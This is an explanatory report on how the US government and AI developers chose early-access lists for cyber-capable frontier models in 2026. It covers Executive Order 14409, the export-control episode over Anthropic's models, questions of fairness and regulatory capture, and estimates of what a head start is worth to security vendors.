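# Fairness and capture when governments help choose who gets early access to frontier AI models

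## What is an early-access list, and why would a government help to choose who is on it?

An early-access list is the set of organisations allowed to use a new artificial intelligence (AI) model before its general release. Such lists became important in 2026, when developers, the companies that build the models, discovered that their newest models could find serious flaws in widely used software. In April, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, opened its strongest model to about fifty organisations but not to the public. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, ran a similar programme. In June the US government began helping to choose who got access. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the Trump administration had approved. OpenAI said at the time that such a process should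 not become "the long-term default".

The list exists so that companies on it can repair their products before criminals use the same model to attack them. As a side effect, those companies can work with the best available tool while their competitors wait, which is why people argue about who gets in.

### Frontier models and staged release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached so far. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines the term by capability alone, with no fixed threshold, and accepts that the boundary moves as the technology improves. California's 2025 statute instead defines a frontier model as a general model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence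 Act* (2025). Anyone with the training records can check whether a model passes that threshold, but computation is a rough guide to what a model can do.

The US federal government considers only a model's skill at cyber operations. Under Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether that skill makes the model a "covered frontier model". The benchmark is classified, and the order does not define the term, an omission the Congressional Research Service pointed out to Congress in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Outsiders therefore have no public standard for checking a decision.

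Staged release means releasing a model in steps instead of all at once. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that OpenAI's researchers feared misuse of the larger versions and wanted to learn from the smaller ones before going further. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) also describes the interval between stages as time to research harms and watch what malicious users do. It gives an example of how an interval can fail. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers, but within 12 days somebody had leaked the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

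Stages can also differ by audience. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends a version in which the developer starts with a small, selected group of users and keeps the model on servers where it can correct or withdraw it. The lists of 2026 follow this pattern, but for a different purpose. OpenAI used the time between GPT-2's release stages to study its own model, whereas the organisations on an early-access list use the time to repair their own software. The choice of members therefore matters far more than it did in 2019, because any competent researcher can study a model, but only the people who control a piece of software can repair it.

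### The safety case for a list

A software vulnerability is an error in a program that an outsider can exploit, for instance to steal data or take control of a machine. Attackers looking for a way in and maintainers looking for errors to fix do the same work to find one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this a dual-use dilemma and warns that safeguards which refuse every security-related request also hamper defenders. Chris Meserole, who heads the industry-supported Frontier Model Forum, told a congressional subcommittee in June that the cyber skills of general-purpose models are "inherently dual-use" (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*).

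Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of its April programme, reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for tight security. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tools had tested five million times. The model also wrote working attacks for many of the flaws.

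If everybody received such a model on the same day, attackers would probably benefit first. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) gives two reasons. Attackers' tasks, such as finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it, are easier to compress into fewer, faster steps than defenders' tasks, which include checking alerts, coordinating several teams and changing systems in daily use. Defenders also have to protect everything, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

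The list is meant to reverse that order. At first, the developer gives the model only to organisations whose software many others depend on. They run it on their own code, check the flaws it finds, and write corrections, or patches, which their customers then install. Meanwhile, the developer builds safeguards that block dangerous requests. An attacker who gets the model at general release should then find fewer flaws to exploit. A list member's head start is the time between its first use of the model and the model's general release.

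Some of these steps have gone better than others. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, according to the first progress update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. Progress was slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Anthropic noted that the customary 90 days for repair had not run out and that it was probably missing some unannounced fixes, but it acknowledged that patching had replaced discovery as the bottleneck. These figures come from Anthropic itself, but outside security firms did most of the checking, and about 91 per cent of the 1,752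 findings checked by then were genuine.

So the head start has to be long enough to fix flaws as well as find them, and a developer does not fully control its length. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, cite estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by three to seven months. The National Academies conclude that control of access may provide extra time but is unlikely to last.

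The delay also has drawbacks. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) supports restricted access but lists three: the public waits longer for useful technology, outsiders cannot easily verify what a developer claims about a model they cannot use, and a sharp line appears between AI "haves and have-nots". Meserole argued in his testimony that the new models' skills lay roughly on a trend that researchers had forecast, and should have surprised nobody. If he is right, developers and governments could write the conditions for admission before the next such model arrives, and would have little excuse for drawing up a list of the "haves" in haste.

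### Why a government might take part

A developer that draws up its own list will start from the organisations it knows. CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that when Anthropic and OpenAI made the choice themselves, they often included major enterprise customers. One innocent reason is that the largest technology companies also maintain much of the software that everyone else runs. But the main argument for a government role is that such a list has gaps.

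One reason to involve the government is its knowledge of which systems matter most. A developer can see which programs are popular, but it is poorly placed to know which port the armed forces would need in a crisis or which water plant would take weeks to restore. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue that the federal government understands these dependencies better and has classified threat intelligence that developers lack. They add that the government itself owns a good deal of software, which no commercial vendor is responsible for repairing.

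The government can also represent organisations that are not large customers of any company. Ee and Kraprayoon describe hospitals, utilities and port authorities as "trailing-edge organizations": they run critical systems, spend too little on security, and form a market too small and scattered to attract vendors. For years many of them were safe because they were not worth a skilled attacker's time. Meserole told Congress that this protection is likely to fade as attacks become cheaper to automate. Executive Order 14409 tells federal agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It also provides for developers and the government to jointly select "trusted partners", the official term for organisations on an early-access list.

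There are two reasons to discount this second argument somewhat. The first is that developers have begun to fill the gap themselves. Anthropic's June expansion added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare, and in September OpenAI pledged $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support through *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. The second is that access alone may do little for a small operator. Axios' *AI hacking era could hit hardest at state and local level* (2026) reports a security official's remark that the head of information technology in some localities might also be the school nurse. It may be more practical to admit the security companies that serve such places, which Ee and Kraprayoon suggest as one way of setting priorities. That may well be sensible, but it also means that a commercial vendor can gain admission on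 the grounds that it serves rural hospitals.

The two arguments justify different amounts of government power. Officials can recommend hospitals and leave the decision to the developer. Secret intelligence is harder to hand over, so it is a better reason for officials to make the choice themselves, but it is also the reason that an excluded company is least able to check. Choosing who receives a powerful tool first gives those chosen an advantage, whatever the intention, although the fact sheet that accompanied the order, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, says the administration is not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

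### Three kinds of fairness

Complaints about early-access lists tend to run together three different things.

Fairness between competitors means that companies in the same market receive access on equal terms, unless there is a safety reason to treat them differently. The security vendors CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were both launch partners of Project Glasswing, and any rival without access had to compete with them. The same issue arises among the developers whose models the government reviews. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies had read the White House's unpublished rules for reviewing frontier models, while open-source developers had mostly missed the preview.

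Fairness between those who need protection depends on whether access goes where an attack would do most harm, or where people are least able to defend themselves, and not on market position. According to Axios, security officials from more than a dozen US states raised this issue in May, when they wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google asking to take part in their testing projects. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) raises the same issue between countries, as Britain's AI Security Institute had access and the European Union had an offer, but most governments had neither. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations will need the most advanced cyber tools, but its list in June had about two hundred.

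Fair procedure concerns how a decision is made, whatever the result. It requires conditions that applicants can read in advance, the same treatment for like cases, reasons for a refusal and some way to challenge it. The US government was not meeting the first requirement in September. CBS News reported that month, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, that the White House had completed its voluntary framework in August but had not published it.

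A list can be chosen by a fair procedure and still leave organizations out unfairly. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. If a government published that figure as the minimum for early access and applied it strictly, the procedure would be fair, but every rural hospital in the country would be excluded.

### Rent, capture and the value of a place

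Three terms from economics and political science describe what can go wrong.

Rent, in this sense, is income that a company earns because access to something is scarce, not because it makes more or better products. When a city caps the number of taxi licences, licence holders can charge more for the same ride. A vendor also earns rent when it wins customers only because its rivals cannot yet use a model.

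Regulatory capture occurs when the people or companies that a public decision regulates or favours steer it away from the public interest and towards their own. For example, hairdressers who sit on a licensing board and vote for ever longer compulsory training, so that fewer new salons open, have captured the board. Capture doesn't require bribery, and the hairdressers may sincerely believe in the training.

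In rent extraction, an official or politician uses power over a valuable permission to obtain money, support or compliance. For example, a mayor might let bar owners know that their alcohol licences will be processed faster after a campaign donation. Companies would capture an early-access list if they shaped the conditions of entry to suit themselves, whereas officials would be extracting rents if they made entry depend on favours.

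All three need something scarce, and places on an early-access list are deliberately limited. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described trusted-partner status as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". A government that wanted to make a place less valuable could admit more organisations or shorten the head start. Admitting more also improves security up to a point, because each new member repairs more code. Beyond that point, each new member is another place from which the model, or the flaws it has found, can leak, and Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt warn that restricted models are already attractive targets for theft. A shorter head start gives excluded competitors less to complain about, but it also gives maintainers less time to patch the flaws, and in May they had patched 75 out of 530.

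## How does the United States decide who gets early access?

Developers and federal officials decide together who gets early access, under a voluntary arrangement set out in an executive order that contains no criteria for admission. People disagree about how much control the officials have, which matters because officials can only hand out favours if they really control who gets in. Part of the history is on record in the order and in company statements, and part comes only from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

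### Before the order

Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing in April 2026. CNBC's July report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, says companies had controlled such choices until then. If that is right, any pressure officials put on Anthropic over the Glasswing list during the spring was informal, and it did not stop Anthropic from expanding the list in June.

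The Congressional Research Service describes earlier agreements that gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI for testing before and after release. These agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for public information about the tests. The order that followed in June covered both testing and which companies would get a model early.

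### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, 60 days to produce a benchmark and a framework.

Clause 3(a) covers the classified benchmark. The NSA director consults several other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA, before deciding that a model is covered. Officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", according to the Federal Register. There is no similar provision for companies that hope to use a model.

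Under the voluntary framework in clause 3(b), a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as covered. It can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, with protection for its trade secrets. It can also "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" who will get early access to the model.

Clause 3(b)(ii) of the order gives the government up to 30 days of access before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", though news reports, including O'Brien's, often describe the 30 days as a period before public release. The government therefore gets access first, the companies on the list second and the public third. The order sets no minimum or maximum length for the companies' head start over the public.

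Clause 3(b)(iii) covers the selection of partners in a single sentence. Its stated purpose is "to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure", and almost any technology company could claim to promote secure innovation. The clause does not specify how many partners can be selected, how to apply, or which official acts for the government. It also has no rule for settling disagreements, such as when a developer wants a particular bank on its list and officials object. The developer is in the stronger position on paper because it can leave a voluntary framework at any time, but its actual position depends on what else the government can do to it.

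A separate clause, 2(c)(iii), gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance on access to security tools by small operators such as rural hospitals. The clause does not make any of these operators a trusted partner, and CISA could comply by helping a hospital use a model that is already on general sale. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the order relies on existing appropriations, which leaves it unclear who would pay for the expanded services to states and localities.

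The disclaimer in clause 3(c) provides that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory system of licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the president could not lawfully have created such a system through this order anyway, because it invokes no statute that would support one, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. The disclaimer only governs how people may read section 3, so it does not prevent an agency from restricting a model under some other law. It also protects developers rather than the companies that want to be on a list, and the order gives those companies nothing they can enforce, because clause 5(c) rules out any right that a person could assert against the government in court.

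### The action against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used another law to apply export controls to two models Anthropic had just released, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. Export controls restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreign countries and foreign nationals. According to O'Brien, the directive barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic took both offline. Americans lost access too, probably because an online service cannot easily tell which of its users are foreign.

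The reason for the action is less clear. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says it was "apparently" prompted by a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The article calls the decision arbitrary because officials had no formal test or agreed threshold to apply. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford who also works for an AI security company, told reporters that he had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those that other public models already posed.

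Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised concerns about the use of AI in war, Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Claude, and Anthropic had sued. Transformer concluded that it was hard to tell whether the action was a safety measure or an attempt to crush a company that officials disliked. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a harshly critical analysis from a left-leaning think tank, accepts that the action "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done much the same.

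The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to return Mythos 5 to what the company called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic the same day that its work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress". Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer model, stayed offline. On 30 June, CNBC reported that, according to Anthropic, the administration had lifted the controls on both models.

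For those few days, only one group of companies could use Mythos 5, and their access depended on federal permission. That permission resulted from an export control and weeks of negotiation. The framework for joint selection did not yet exist. The government approved a limited release, but it is unclear whether officials also reviewed the list of companies.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI announced its own restricted release on the same day, and in this case there is good evidence that the government caused it. In a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-5.6 Sol was launching in limited preview "at the request of the US government", although the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI had judged that the model did not cross its risk threshold, though it acknowledged that there could be unforeseen risks. Without the request,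 the model would probably not have had an early-access list.

The evidence on who chose the roughly 20 customers is weaker. According to O'Brien, the administration had approved them. OpenAI's announcement, as the Center for American Progress quotes it, refers to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". This wording shows that OpenAI told the government about the customers, but not whether it waited for officials to agree. Both descriptions would be accurate if OpenAI proposed the names and officials could object. OpenAI had not named any of the customers when O'Brien wrote.

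Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got the newest model, with no law or process behind it. Her description fits O'Brien's account, but she is a political opponent interpreting the same events, so it does not confirm that officials chose the companies.

On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch by OpenAI, according to the Center for American Progress. Officials therefore influenced when the customers' head start began and ended, regardless of who chose the customers. For a competitor outside the group, the end date may matter as much as who was included.

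The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI's consent was voluntary in name only, because the company had just watched the government force a rival's models off the market. This is a reasonable inference. Both companies were also exploring stock market listings, so it was a bad time to have a product blocked. But no public document shows officials threatening OpenAI, and the company described the restriction as a temporary step towards wider availability.

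### Do officials now pick the companies?

CNBC's report of 17 July went further than anything on record. Two people familiar with the matter said the administration had begun dictating which companies and other organisations could use the latest models. The report also says, citing a single unnamed person for each claim, that a new government programme called Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of deciding which companies got access, and that future releases to partners would need explicit government approval of those partners.

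A White House official denied part of this. The official told CNBC that the White House does not approve releases by private companies, that developers can choose whether to take part in tests and meetings, and that they alone decide the "timing and scope of releases".

These accounts conflict less than they first appear to. The official was talking about whether and how a company releases a model. CNBC's sources were talking mainly about which partners receive it first, and the executive order openly gives the government a part in that choice. "Scope" might cover the selection of partners, or only whether a release is limited or general. Officials may never formally approve a release but still have the final word on the list of partners. The denial about timing is harder to accept. It is true in the sense that OpenAI could legally have refused the request in June, but the company delayed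 its launch because officials asked.

CNBC's account also warrants caution. Gold Eagle is the clearinghouse that clause 2(d) of the order called for. The clause tasks it with coordinating the search for software flaws, confirming them and helping to distribute patches. The order does not mention giving it a say in who gets access to models, so either the source overstated the programme's role or officials gave it that power themselves. The second is plausible, because officials who coordinate who scans which software would have a practical reason to care who has the best scanning tool. But the claim rests on one person describing the programme in the week it started.

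Later coverage does not necessarily add evidence. The headline of Constantin (2026), *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, presents the change as settled, but the article attributes the claim to the same CNBC report and its two sources. CNBC's timing is also hard to reconcile with O'Brien's account of the June preview. If the companies themselves chose who got access until mid-July, OpenAI's customers in that preview cannot have needed the approval that O'Brien described.

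### The unpublished framework

The framework was due on 1 August. On 4 August, White House staff went through the finished document with invited companies. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, three people familiar with the discussions said that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and would give details only to companies taking part. The White House declined to comment. The order does not require publication.

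What outsiders know of the contents comes from people briefed on those meetings. Axios' *Scoop*, a report on what was in the document, gives the fullest account:

- A covered frontier model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework has no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or of a national security risk.
- Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are exempt.
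- During the 30-day review, models stay in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses them.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, and no single office is responsible for it.

Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported the exemption for open models in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, so the detail comes from more than one outlet. Nvidia, whose chief executive is a prominent advocate of open models, had staff at the meetings. An access list would make little sense for an open model after release, since anyone can download it. But under the exemption, two developers with equally capable models could be treated differently because of how they distribute them.

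The reported definition also gives officials more discretion than the order seemed to. The order has one test, cyber skill, and officials could apply its threshold consistently to every developer, even though the threshold is secret. Whether a model is "state-of-the-art" depends on how it compares with other models, so the standard changes whenever a better one appears. Sources told Axios that many companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework.

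Involving several offices might make it harder for one official to favour a friend, but it also makes it harder for an excluded company to find out who turned it down.

The public knows least about the choice of trusted partners. Axios could not establish which partners would get early access, or whether a foreign government could be one. In September, The Information was still reporting confusion about membership. Google's and Anthropic's announcements give companies some information about those developers' programmes, but the federal government has published no equivalent for companies that want to become trusted partners.

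Stan reported on 9 September that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the framework published, and the Center for American Progress mentions a letter from several senators asking for information. The think tank also describes a hypothetical case in which the administration, before an election, secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner and leaves out its Democratic counterpart. No published rule would forbid this, though there is no evidence that anything like it has happened.

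### The position in December 2026

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers, who has access to the document, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, so the two articles represent one critic's view. CBS News had already reported in September that the framework was unpublished, so that fact does not rest on Conner alone.

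Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is the best-documented case from the autumn. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, announced it on 28 October as Google's strongest model, with particular skill in cybersecurity. Google gave access first to "a subset of cyber defenders" and planned to widen it through its Fairwind Program. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, had introduced Fairwind in September as a limited programme for governments and trusted partners. The German AI news site KIberblick reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) that Fairwind has more than 650 members and that applicants fill in a form and undergo a background check.

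TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*, a software directory's summary of Google's announcement, notes that the company was taking part in the government's voluntary process for testing models before release. This does not mean that officials chose the first users. Franzen (2026), in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, described Google as granting access itself, within a programme that it curates. This is only slight evidence against official selection, since a company could clear its list of users with officials and still grant access itself. The term "trusted partners" does not settle the question either, because Google, OpenAI and the executive order all use it, and a company can call its customers trusted partners without any federal decision about them.

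*Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced on 10 November that the model was open to developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers. The first defenders therefore had a head start of about two weeks, close to the 12 days between OpenAI's June preview and its clearance. Two cases are too few to show a standard length, but they suggest that a place on a list currently gives days or weeks of exclusive use rather than months, although Anthropic kept Mythos Preview restricted for longer.

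It is still unclear who chose the first users of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In July, one anonymous source told CNBC that future early-access lists would need federal approval. If the source was right, the rule should also have applied to these two models, but a prediction is not evidence of what happened with either.

The most visible agreement between the government and the developers in this period does not concern early access. On 29 September, Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises its subjects as internal controls, audits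 and board oversight. The companies also promised to work to keep their tools from unintentionally hacking into other systems, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

The accord had no dates until early December, when the signatories agreed on some with a White House task force. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary, and none concerns who receives a model first. The auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, so they would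 have no reason to examine an early-access list unless a company asked them to.

| Question | On record | Reported from unnamed sources | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses trusted partners? | The order provides for developers and the government to choose together | Officials decide, according to CNBC; the White House denies approving releases | Who prevails if they disagree |
| What are the criteria? | One sentence of purpose in the order | Officials took invited companies through a framework on 4 August, according to Axios | The criteria, if the framework has any |
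| Which models does the framework cover? | Those above a classified threshold of cyber skill | Closed, state-of-the-art models only, according to Axios | The threshold and the meaning of "state-of-the-art" |
| Who was in the GPT-5.6 preview? | A small group whose participation OpenAI shared with the government | No names | Whether officials rejected or added anyone |
| Who chose the first users of the autumn models? | Google gave Gemini 4 Carbon first to selected cyber defenders | Future lists would need federal approval, according to one of CNBC's sources | Whether officials chose for Carbon, GPT-6 Astra or Claude Mythos 5.2 |
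| Is the framework public? | It was not on 13 October, according to Conner | The White House had no plan to publish it, according to Axios | Whether that plan has changed |
| Does the September accord affect early access? | None of its December or January deadlines does | Nothing | Whether later commitments will |

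## What is a head start worth, and who loses by being left out?

No company appears to have published how much it has earned from early access. The evidence is mostly counts of software flaws, share prices and members' own announcements. Members have clearly found many more flaws in their own products, but there is almost no evidence about their sales.

### How access becomes money

The best evidence concerns members' own software. A vendor that finds a flaw before an attacker does may avoid an emergency repair or a breach, and it has a safer product to sell. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares the public vulnerability records of 13 Project Glasswing members with those of 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from its models. Relative to the Chinese firms, members disclosed about 120 per cent more flaws after they gained access, or roughly 36 extra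 per company per month. The average member went from publishing about four flaws a month that its own staff had found to publishing 32.

Comparing members with Chinese firms is a poor way to measure commercial advantage, because many of the Chinese firms in the sample make routers and cameras, and all follow different disclosure rules. Mosk also compared the members with 26 large non-Chinese firms that were not launch partners, including nine security vendors. The increase was only about 40 per cent against this group, and the statistical evidence was weaker. That figure may be too low, because the comparison stops in May, before members' disclosures peaked, and some of the 26 may have been among the 40 or so organisations that Anthropic admitted in April without naming them. But one would expect a smaller gap anyway, because non-Chinese firms outside the list could use good public models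 from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the Chinese firms could not.

Finding more flaws has not yet led to fewer attacks. Members disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch. Mosk expects any fall to take time, because most of the attacks seen by September were probably developed before the programme began.

Members' own results are impressive but selective. Anthropic reported in May that Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and that a Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times the usual number of patches. A partner bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, one of the few benefits with a dollar figure. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to members. That averages up to $2 million for each of about 50 organisations, although nothing suggests that Anthropic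 divided it evenly.

All this assumes the restricted model is better than what everybody else can use. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* denies this, calling the programme "a fantastic PR move" and saying it is "just not true" that Mythos is better at finding flaws, but it offers no measurements. In a US government test that Mosk cites, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, against 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Anthropic's best public model at the time. The test suggests a real gap, but it only partly answers Schneier because it measures skill at turning known flaws into working attacks rather than finding new ones.

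Members could also build products on the model before their rivals, but Glasswing's terms limited this. Anthropic supplied the model for defensive work on members' own software and open-source software. Members still learned how to run such a model over large amounts of code and wrote tools for doing so. In May, Anthropic offered these tools to qualifying customers for use with public models, which gave outsiders some of the same know-how. A security vendor's own software is also its product, so defending it is hard to separate from developing it. Salivio (2026), in *Zscaler joins Anthropic Project Glasswing on cyber AI*, reported that the security company Zscaler planned to use Mythos to look for flaws in its Zero Trust Exchange, the platform it sells to customers.

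Companies can use their membership in marketing. Zscaler (2026) announced on its investor website that it was "proud to be part of" the project, and described the members as organisations that "either operate or protect our country's critical infrastructure". A competitor outside the programme may protect just as much infrastructure, but it cannot cite Anthropic's selection as proof. This benefit can outlast the head start, because a vendor can keep mentioning its membership after everyone has the model.

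Early access also lets companies know in advance what a model can do and when it will arrive. Many Glasswing partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement on 7 April. The public first heard of the model through a Fortune report in March, which sent shares in Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike sharply lower, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026). Companies that already had the model could plan repairs and sales campaigns around it, and their staff could in principle have traded on what they knew. A vendor that knew when its competitors would get access could also try to close the most important contracts before then.

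Members may also influence how a model is tested and who gets it next. Anthropic expanded the list in June after several weeks of collaboration with existing partners, outside maintainers and the US government, among others. There is no sign that a partner used this collaboration to keep out a rival, but an outsider would find it hard to tell.

For developers, the equivalent advantage is knowing how the government will review their models. The coalition that wanted the framework published argued that secrecy could entrench the most powerful labs, as Gold reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026). The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* points out that a review is a compliance cost, and that a company can build for the review if it knows the parameters in advance. It is uncertain how much companies lost by missing the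 August preview. If the framework exempts open models, as several outlets reported, some of those companies had little to prepare for.

### What investors thought

If investors had thought a place on the list was valuable, members' shares should have outperformed those of unlisted rivals. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* gives the changes in closing share prices for 9 April, two days after the announcement.

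| Security company | Launch partner? | Share price on 9 April |
|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Yes | Down 3.9% |
| CrowdStrike | Yes | Down 7.5% |
| SentinelOne | No | Down 5.4% |
| Zscaler | No | Down 11.4% |

The two partners' shares fell by 5.7 per cent on average and the other two companies' by 8.4 per cent. This is very weak evidence that membership had some value, because four companies on one day are too few to separate the effect of membership from everything else that moves a share price. CrowdStrike, a partner, fell further than SentinelOne, which was not. Analysts also had other doubts about Zscaler, which joined the project within two weeks.

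Membership did not protect a company's shares. The wider market rose that day, but shares in security and software companies fell on fears that AI would disrupt their business. Investors seem to have cared much more about how the model might affect the industry than about which companies could use it first.

### An illustration: two vendors and $300 million of contracts

An example with invented numbers shows how a head start could become revenue. Suppose two security vendors compete for $300 million of contracts, which customers renew evenly over a year. If neither vendor has early access, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning any contract. If only one has it, its chance rises to 65 per cent and its rival's falls to 35 per cent.

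An eight-week head start covers 8/52 of the year's contracts, or about $46 million. The vendor with access can expect to win an extra 15 per cent of that, about $6.9 million, and its rival loses the same amount. Each vendor can therefore expect to win about $13.8 million more in contracts if it gets access than if its rival does.

| Head start | Contracts renewed during it | Gain for the only listed vendor | Gap between being listed and seeing the rival listed |
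|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | $11.5 million | $1.7 million | $3.5 million |
| 8 weeks | $46 million | $6.9 million | $13.8 million |
| 6 months | $150 million | $22.5 million | $45 million |

If both vendors get in, each is back to 50 per cent and neither gains anything. But joining is worth $6.9 million to a vendor whatever its rival does, because it either takes the lead or wins back what it was losing, so both have a reason to spend money on getting a place. A developer or government can remove the gap by admitting direct competitors on the same day, without delaying anyone's repairs.

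The weakest assumption is that early access raises a vendor's chance of winning a contract by 15 percentage points, because nobody seems to have measured this effect. With an eight-week head start, each point is worth about $460,000, so a three-point advantage would bring in $1.4 million instead of $6.9 million. These amounts are also revenue, not profit, and membership brings burdens. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warns that the government may ask companies that want to be trusted partners to disclose sensitive information and agree to continuing collaboration.

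The value of a head start probably does not grow in proportion to its length, although the table shows it that way. Customers can put off a renewal for two weeks if they know the other vendor is about to get the same model. They are less likely to wait six months, and if they sign a three-year contract instead, the excluded vendor has to wait three years for another chance.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, with a head start of about two weeks, belongs near the top of the table. Glasswing's launch partners were closer to the middle, since about nine weeks passed between the April announcement and the release of Fable 5, the first public model of the same class, and many partners had started earlier. If Anthropic was right to expect comparable models from other companies within six to twelve months, six months is near the longest head start an early-access list could offer.

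### Who is left out

Small security vendors stand to lose the most sales. ABI Research, a market research firm, accepts that giving Mythos to the largest software and security companies was practical, but argues that it added to their existing market power. Smaller vendors also had to look for flaws in their own code with weaker tools. Such tools were still useful, since users of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that runs on a public model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

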